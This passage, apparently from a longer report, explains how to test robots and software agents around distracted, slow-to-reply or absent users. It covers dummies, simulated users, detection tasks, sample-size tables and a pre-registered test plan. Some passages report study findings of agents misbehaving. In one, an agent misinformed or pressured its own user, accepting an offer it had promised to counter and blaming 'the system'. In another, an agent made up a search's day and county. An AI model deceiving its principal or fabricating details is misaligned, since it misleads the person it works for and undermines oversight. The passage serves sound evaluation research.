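The report shouldn't depend entirely on the model's honesty or memory. The software that runs the model's commands can record any command that failed or that the checker blocked, and add it to the report automatically. It should leave out trivial failures, such as a connection that worked on the second try, or the user will learn to skip the list.

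### Does waiting defeat the purpose of delegating?

People hand work to an agent so that they don't have to supervise it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the company's earlier default, which had the agent ask before every command and file change. If an agent stops at 6 p.m. to ask about a file name and its user doesn't return until morning, it loses a night of work.

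Users' behavior supports the objection. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic. The share rises to more than 40% with experience, according to a summary of the same study on a forum of CFA UK, a society for investment professionals. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who use the automatic checker complete about 25% more code changes. They chose to use it, so they may have been more productive anyway, but having fewer interruptions probably made some difference.

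The objection is a convincing argument against asking about everything, but a much less convincing one against waiting before the few steps that nobody can reverse. In the file example, if the agent had to wait before every move, the writer might as well do the job herself. But it can move 37 folders without asking and leave the other three until she finishes her report, and she loses nothing by that delay.

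Waiting is worse when much of the work depends on one early decision. An agent converting a company's records overnight may need to know at the second step which of two customer lists is correct. It can reduce the delay by looking for such decisions before it starts and asking about them while the user is still paying attention. If one turns up later, it can sometimes prepare both versions and let the user choose in the morning, since the extra computing time usually matters less than a lost night.

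Users can also authorize an irreversible step in advance. If the writer says that the agent may permanently delete anything in her downloads folder, it doesn't need to ask about each file. But her permission covers only what she had in mind when she gave it. If the agent finds the only copy of a signed contract there, it should leave the contract alone and mention it at the top of the report.

Sometimes waiting is harmful, as when a bill is due at midnight and the amount is twice what the user normally pays. The agent should interrupt if it can, because the question is urgent and only the user can answer it. If the user doesn't respond, the agent should choose the option that is easiest to fix if it turns out to be wrong. A $20 late fee is a smaller loss than a $4,000 payment to a fraudster, so the agent should leave the bill unpaid. If the bill is for insurance that will lapse at midnight,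 paying may be safer, but only if the user has already authorized the agent to pay it.

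## How can behavior toward distracted people be tested?

Developers often test a new robot or agent on volunteers who know what it is and have little else to do. These volunteers make the system look safer than it is because they help prevent accidents. In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, even the robot that did the most to avoid people did only about a quarter of the avoiding, and the walkers did the rest. Someone who counted only collisions would have credited the robot with avoiding that the walkers did.

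### A surprise works once

One remedy is to surprise people, as the gorilla studies did. This works about once per participant, because anyone who has been asked about one surprise will watch for the next. Even a hint can spoil the surprise. Hults and colleagues criticize a survey that let participants read a question about whether they knew the radiology gorilla study while they were still looking at the images.

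Later trials are still useful as controls. In *Does hunger promote the detection of foods?*, a picture of food or furniture appeared without warning while participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. It appeared again three trials later, when they might expect it, and once more when they only had to watch the screen. Someone who misses the picture on that last trial may have trouble seeing it at all, so their earlier miss is poor evidence about attention.

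Some participants expect a surprise. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* excluded 3 of 198 participants from one task and 13 from another for this reason. Anyone testing a robot should ask participants afterward whether they expected a surprise, and recruit a few extra people to replace those who did.

The distracted walkers in the hallway met the robot about 18 times each, and a gong announced every meeting. The trials usefully measured how distracted people cope with a robot they expect, but not how they cope with one that surprises them.

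### What each method measures

A *secondary task* is an extra task given to people in an experiment to occupy their attention. It should make the same demands as the job it stands in for. In a study by Goyal and colleagues, people walked while listening to a passage read at 90 words a minute, which left their eyes free except when they answered questions. This is a fair imitation of a phone call, but a poor imitation of inspecting metal for scratches, because inspection keeps the eyes busy.

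The researcher also has to check that the task distracts people. In the hallway, distracted people reported more mental demand and walked more slowly, and the robot changed speed more abruptly around them. A good score on the secondary task also suggests distraction, provided the researcher measures it during the encounter. If people stop answering questions whenever the robot comes near, they aren't distracted during the encounter itself.

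The *detection response task*, which ISO has standardized for research on drivers, measures how much mental capacity a task leaves free. Every three to five seconds, a small light flashes or a motor buzzes on the skin, and the participant presses a button attached to one finger. Slower presses and more misses indicate a heavier load. If people take 0.40 seconds to respond while tightening bolts, but 0.55 seconds when a robot is also talking to them, the robot's messages are using up attention, even if the bolts get done on time. The method can't show whether anyone saw the robot's arm, and the buzzing is a small distraction too.

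A researcher can test what people know about their surroundings by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking them. Mica Endsley developed this method for pilots in the 1980s. In a factory simulation, the researcher might ask where the robot arm is and what it will do next. The answers show whether people understood what they saw, which an eye tracker can't show. But people may react to something they can't recall a moment later, and after the first pause they may start memorizing whatever they expect to be asked. The answers also don't show whether the robot is safe.

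Driving simulators let researchers test situations that would be too dangerous to create on a road, such as a driver watching a film while the car heads toward a stopped truck. The simulators record how soon the driver responds, how hard they brake and how well they steer. However, people may take more risks than they would in traffic because a crash can't physically harm them. They also know they are in the laboratory for only an hour, so they probably expect something to go wrong in that time.

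On test tracks, a moving platform carries a soft dummy into the path of a car. Euro NCAP's tests include a child-sized dummy that emerges from behind parked cars. A dummy never looks up or jumps back, so it is a good stand-in for a person who notices nothing, and engineers can repeat a run as often as they like. But it usually moves in a straight line at a steady speed, in scenarios the manufacturer knows in advance. Uber's software failed with a woman pushing a bicycle, and software that brakes for a dummy might still fail in a case like that.

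To test contact, an engineer lets the robot hit a force sensor mounted behind a spring and a rubber pad that imitate a body part. A pressure-sensitive film shows where the force is concentrated. The engineer compares both the peak force in the first half second and the force that remains afterward with the limits for that body part.

The way the instrument is mounted strongly affects the force it measures. A sensor bolted to a table behaves like a trapped hand. By the contact formula used earlier, the light Panda arm moving at 0.5 m/s would exert about 320 newtons on a fixed sensor as stiff as a hand, but only about 100 on a hand that is free to move. An engineer who overlooks this may fail a harmless robot when using a fixed sensor, or pass a robot that would crush a trapped hand when using a sensor on a sliding carriage.

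Force measurements also can't show that the limits are right. Zanella and colleagues point out that the pain studies behind these limits used only slow, sustained pressure, so the limits for a sudden blow depend on a scaling factor.

### Simulating a user who is busy

Developers often test software agents with *simulated users*, language models that play a person with a goal and some private information. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) used one that volunteers very little. In an example based on one of its tasks, a woman asks the agent to move a family dinner without saying which time she prefers. The simulated user gives the time if the agent asks. Across 12 models, 29.5% of attempts at tasks with missing information ended without the agent consulting the user. This figure probably overstates how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the task writers kept only tasks that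 a strong model had failed to solve without help.

An absent user is the easiest to simulate, since the test software never replies, but the scoring rule takes more thought. *AgentAbstain* (2026) doesn't count an agent as holding back if it takes a consequential action and only then adds a warning. This rule is right for a user who won't read the warning until evening. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that state their assumptions from those that treat a guess as fact, which helps testers judge whether a returning user could find the mistake.

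A user who replies without giving any guidance is a separate case. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated sales and contracts on behalf of simulated users. Some users answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". In 8.6% of those episodes, the agent misinformed or pressured its own user. One agent promised to make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's offer and blamed "the system". The rate was higher, at 14.3%, when the user took an active part, and it varied widely between models. This misbehavior was almost unrelated to how good a deal the agent got, so a test that scored only the deal would have missed it.

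A tester can simulate a user who replies late with the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026). In each period the person is available with a fixed probability a, so the first opportunity to answer comes after 1/a periods on average. If a is 0.2 and a period lasts ten minutes, the average is 50 minutes, and the chance that the person is unavailable for ten periods in a row is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Real absences tend to come in blocks, such as a two-hour meeting or a night's sleep, so a tester should add some long absences to the simulation.

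Simulating terse users takes more care, because an agent can't be blamed for lacking a fact that the user never gave. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, shortened some messages to the style of "Book train, 2" and cut others off mid-word. Their software tracks which facts have reached the agent and makes the simulated user supply the rest later. They also simulated users who become angry at delays. These behaviors substantially reduced the tested agents' success.

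In an example from *HoosierHelp* (2026), a simulated user looking for housing assistance in Brazil, Indiana, told an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, to hurry up. The agent made up a day, a time and a county for its search, and recommended the wrong service.

To simulate a user who approves without reading, the test software clicks "yes" to every request or to a realistic share of them. Approving everything is the strictest test and requires no estimate of how careless people are. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved about 86% of dangerous commands. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully. In either version of the test, the tester plants a harmful step, such as deleting the only copy of a folder, and checks whether anything other than the user stops it.

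### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) checked 312 replies from simulated users and found only four wrong. But accurate replies can still be unrealistic, because they can be much clearer and more patient than a real person's.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 tasks with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for one simulator, GPT-4o. People were also less polite than the simulators and gave less information at once. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

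Simulated users can make an agent look either worse or better than it is with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent succeeded with American participants in about 31% of attempts at the hardest tasks, which it had never completed with a simulated user. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's overall score by up to nine percentage points. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulator predicted its success less accurately for the African American Vernacular English speakers.

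Better simulators are possible but hard to make. When Zhou and colleagues told a model about the differences they had found, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an automated search to find instructions that make simulated users more varied, and judges took the results for human 80.4% of the time. Terse messages alone don't make a simulator realistic. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users needed far fewer words than any simulator to convey each part of a request, but a third of their messages only repeated what they had already said.

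The people in Zhou's and Seshadri's experiments were playing customers and had no other work to do, so even the human results describe users who were paying attention. To learn how busy people answer an agent, researchers would have to give participants some other demanding task. Until they do, simulated users are better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are, except when the user is silent, since software can imitate silence perfectly.

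### What to measure

The most important measure is the harm that occurs when the person does nothing. For a robot, this might be the force of a collision, and for an agent, the number of files that can't be recovered. A good result on another measure can't make up for a bad result on this one.

*The system's share of the avoidance* shows whether people are rescuing it. Goyal and colleagues calculated this share from how close the robot and walker would come if both kept their current speed and direction:

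conflict = max(0, 1 − predicted distance / d₀)

d₀ is the distance between their centers at which they would touch. If d₀ is 0.6 m and they are on course to come within 0.3 m, the conflict is 0.5. The software then compares what each of them did with what would have happened if they had not changed course. If the robot's change reduced the conflict by 0.1 and the walker's by 0.3, the robot did 25% of the avoiding. With a person who doesn't react, it has to do all of it.

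*Damage to the primary task* is how much worse people do their own work when the system is running than when it is switched off. It includes the harm done by interruptions. Zhang and colleagues' measure of the attention cost of agents' questions does not include this damage.

*Errors discovered too late* are mistakes that the person finds only when nobody can undo them. Asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal these errors. Of the conversations that failed an automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people judged 70.6% successful. The agent may have found another acceptable solution in some of them, but in others the customer may not have known that the record was wrong. A tester therefore has to inspect the records and check whether the person found each error while someone could still undo it.

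### How many people does a test need?

Suppose a researcher surprises 45 people once each and the robot hurts nobody. If the robot's true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)⁴⁵. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time. For n people this is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
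|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a test of 45 people produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be about one in 16. Splitting them into groups leaves more uncertainty about each group. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* surprised 45 people under three levels of load, with 15 people at each. That can be enough to detect a large difference in how many people notice something, but no injuries among 15 people would be very weak evidence of safety.

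Showing that the failure rate is below 1% requires testing about 300 people with no failures, or 473 if the plan allows for one. Surprising the same 45 people seven times each would not be enough, because only the first time is a real surprise and a person tends to react similarly each time.

Even a 1% failure rate is far too high when the failure is an injury, because a worker who had one such encounter a week could expect to be hurt about once every two years. Experiments with volunteers are therefore a poor way to prove that a robot is safe. Dummies and silent simulated users are much better for proving safety because they don't learn from earlier trials. Volunteers can show how people behave around the system and what burden it places on them.

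### A model test for a robot arm

Suppose a company wants to test the arm that loads a machine beside the factory worker. Its engineers first test how the arm behaves around a person who doesn't respond to it. They put a dummy with force sensors in its head and hands on a motorized rail, and program it with movements recorded from real workers, such as stepping backward, straightening up and reaching for a dropped bolt. They vary the lighting and clothing and sometimes block part of a sensor's view. At one minute per run, 3,000 runs take 50 hours. Volunteers take part only if the arm passes these tests.

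The company then assigns 120 people at random to two groups of 60. Everyone tightens bolts while the arm works nearby. On the twelfth cycle, the arm takes a new route that passes closer to the bench, though never closer than the protective separation distance. The researchers have told the attentive group that the route will change and asked them to watch for it. The distracted group doesn't know about the new route and has to remember a changing sequence of bolts. Afterward, the researchers ask everyone what they noticed and whether they expected it, then repeat the new route while people only watch.

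The company writes down these criteria before the first run:

| Part of the test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Dummy, 3,000 runs | No contact exceeds the force or pressure limits |
| Both groups | The moving arm keeps the protective distance from every person |
| Distracted group | The arm does at least 90% of the avoiding |
| Both groups | People tighten at most 5% fewer bolts than with the arm switched off, and make no more errors |
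| Check on the distraction | At least 30 percentage points fewer people notice the new route in the distracted group than in the attentive group |

If the last criterion isn't met, the result is void, because the arm hasn't been tested around distracted people. Setting the numbers in advance stops the company from choosing a convenient threshold later or ending the test early while the results look good. The numbers are judgments, and a heavier arm would justify stricter ones.

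Comparing the three conditions also helps engineers find the fault. If the arm does well with attentive people but badly with distracted ones, it depends on people noticing it. If it does well with both groups but hits the dummy, people have been getting out of its way, perhaps without realizing it. Passing the dummy runs puts the failure rate below 0.1%, but only for the kinds of movement and conditions that the engineers included.

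The same design works for the agent that clears out files. The agent is tested with one simulated user who answers carefully, one who replies hours late and approves most requests unread, and one who never replies. The main criterion is that the agent permanently loses no files when the user never replies. A smaller group of real people then writes a report while the agent works, so researchers can measure how much writing time they lose and how many mistakes they find before the recovery period ends.

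### Surprising people fairly

Researchers normally tell volunteers what will happen to them, but volunteers who have been told about a surprise will expect it. A common compromise is to describe the risks fully and the purpose only in general terms. Goyal and colleagues told their participants that the study was about impressions of robot navigation, without giving its specific aims, and debriefed them at the end. The consent form can also say that the researchers will explain some details afterward, as long as such statements are routine enough not to put people on guard. After the explanation, participants should be free to withdraw their data.

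Concealment is acceptable only if the surprise is harmless even when the person reacts in the worst possible way. This is another reason to test with the dummy first. Someone startled by a robot might step back into a shelf or drop a tool, so the room has to be safe too. Surgeons should be surprised only while working on a mannequin.

Employees who take part in these tests need extra protection because they may find it hard to refuse their employer. An outside team can recruit them and keep individual results from their managers. A worker who fails to notice a robot during a test has behaved as most people would, and the debriefing should make that clear.

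### What field data can add

Records from real use can show how people behave after a year of using a reliable machine, which an hour-long experiment can't. They also include situations that no tester thought of. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A tester can turn each of these into a simulated user or a planted error.

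Such reports don't show how often failures happen, because nobody counts the uneventful sessions. A company can estimate the rate by recording every encounter, including those in which the robot stopped for someone who never reacted. These near misses are far more common than injuries, so they reveal a problem sooner. If 10,000 recorded encounters include no injury, the injury rate is probably below 0.03%, provided that injured people would have reported it and that conditions stay the same.

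A software update can suddenly change those conditions. The old record is then weak evidence about the new version, so the company should repeat the dummy runs with it before it works beside anyone.
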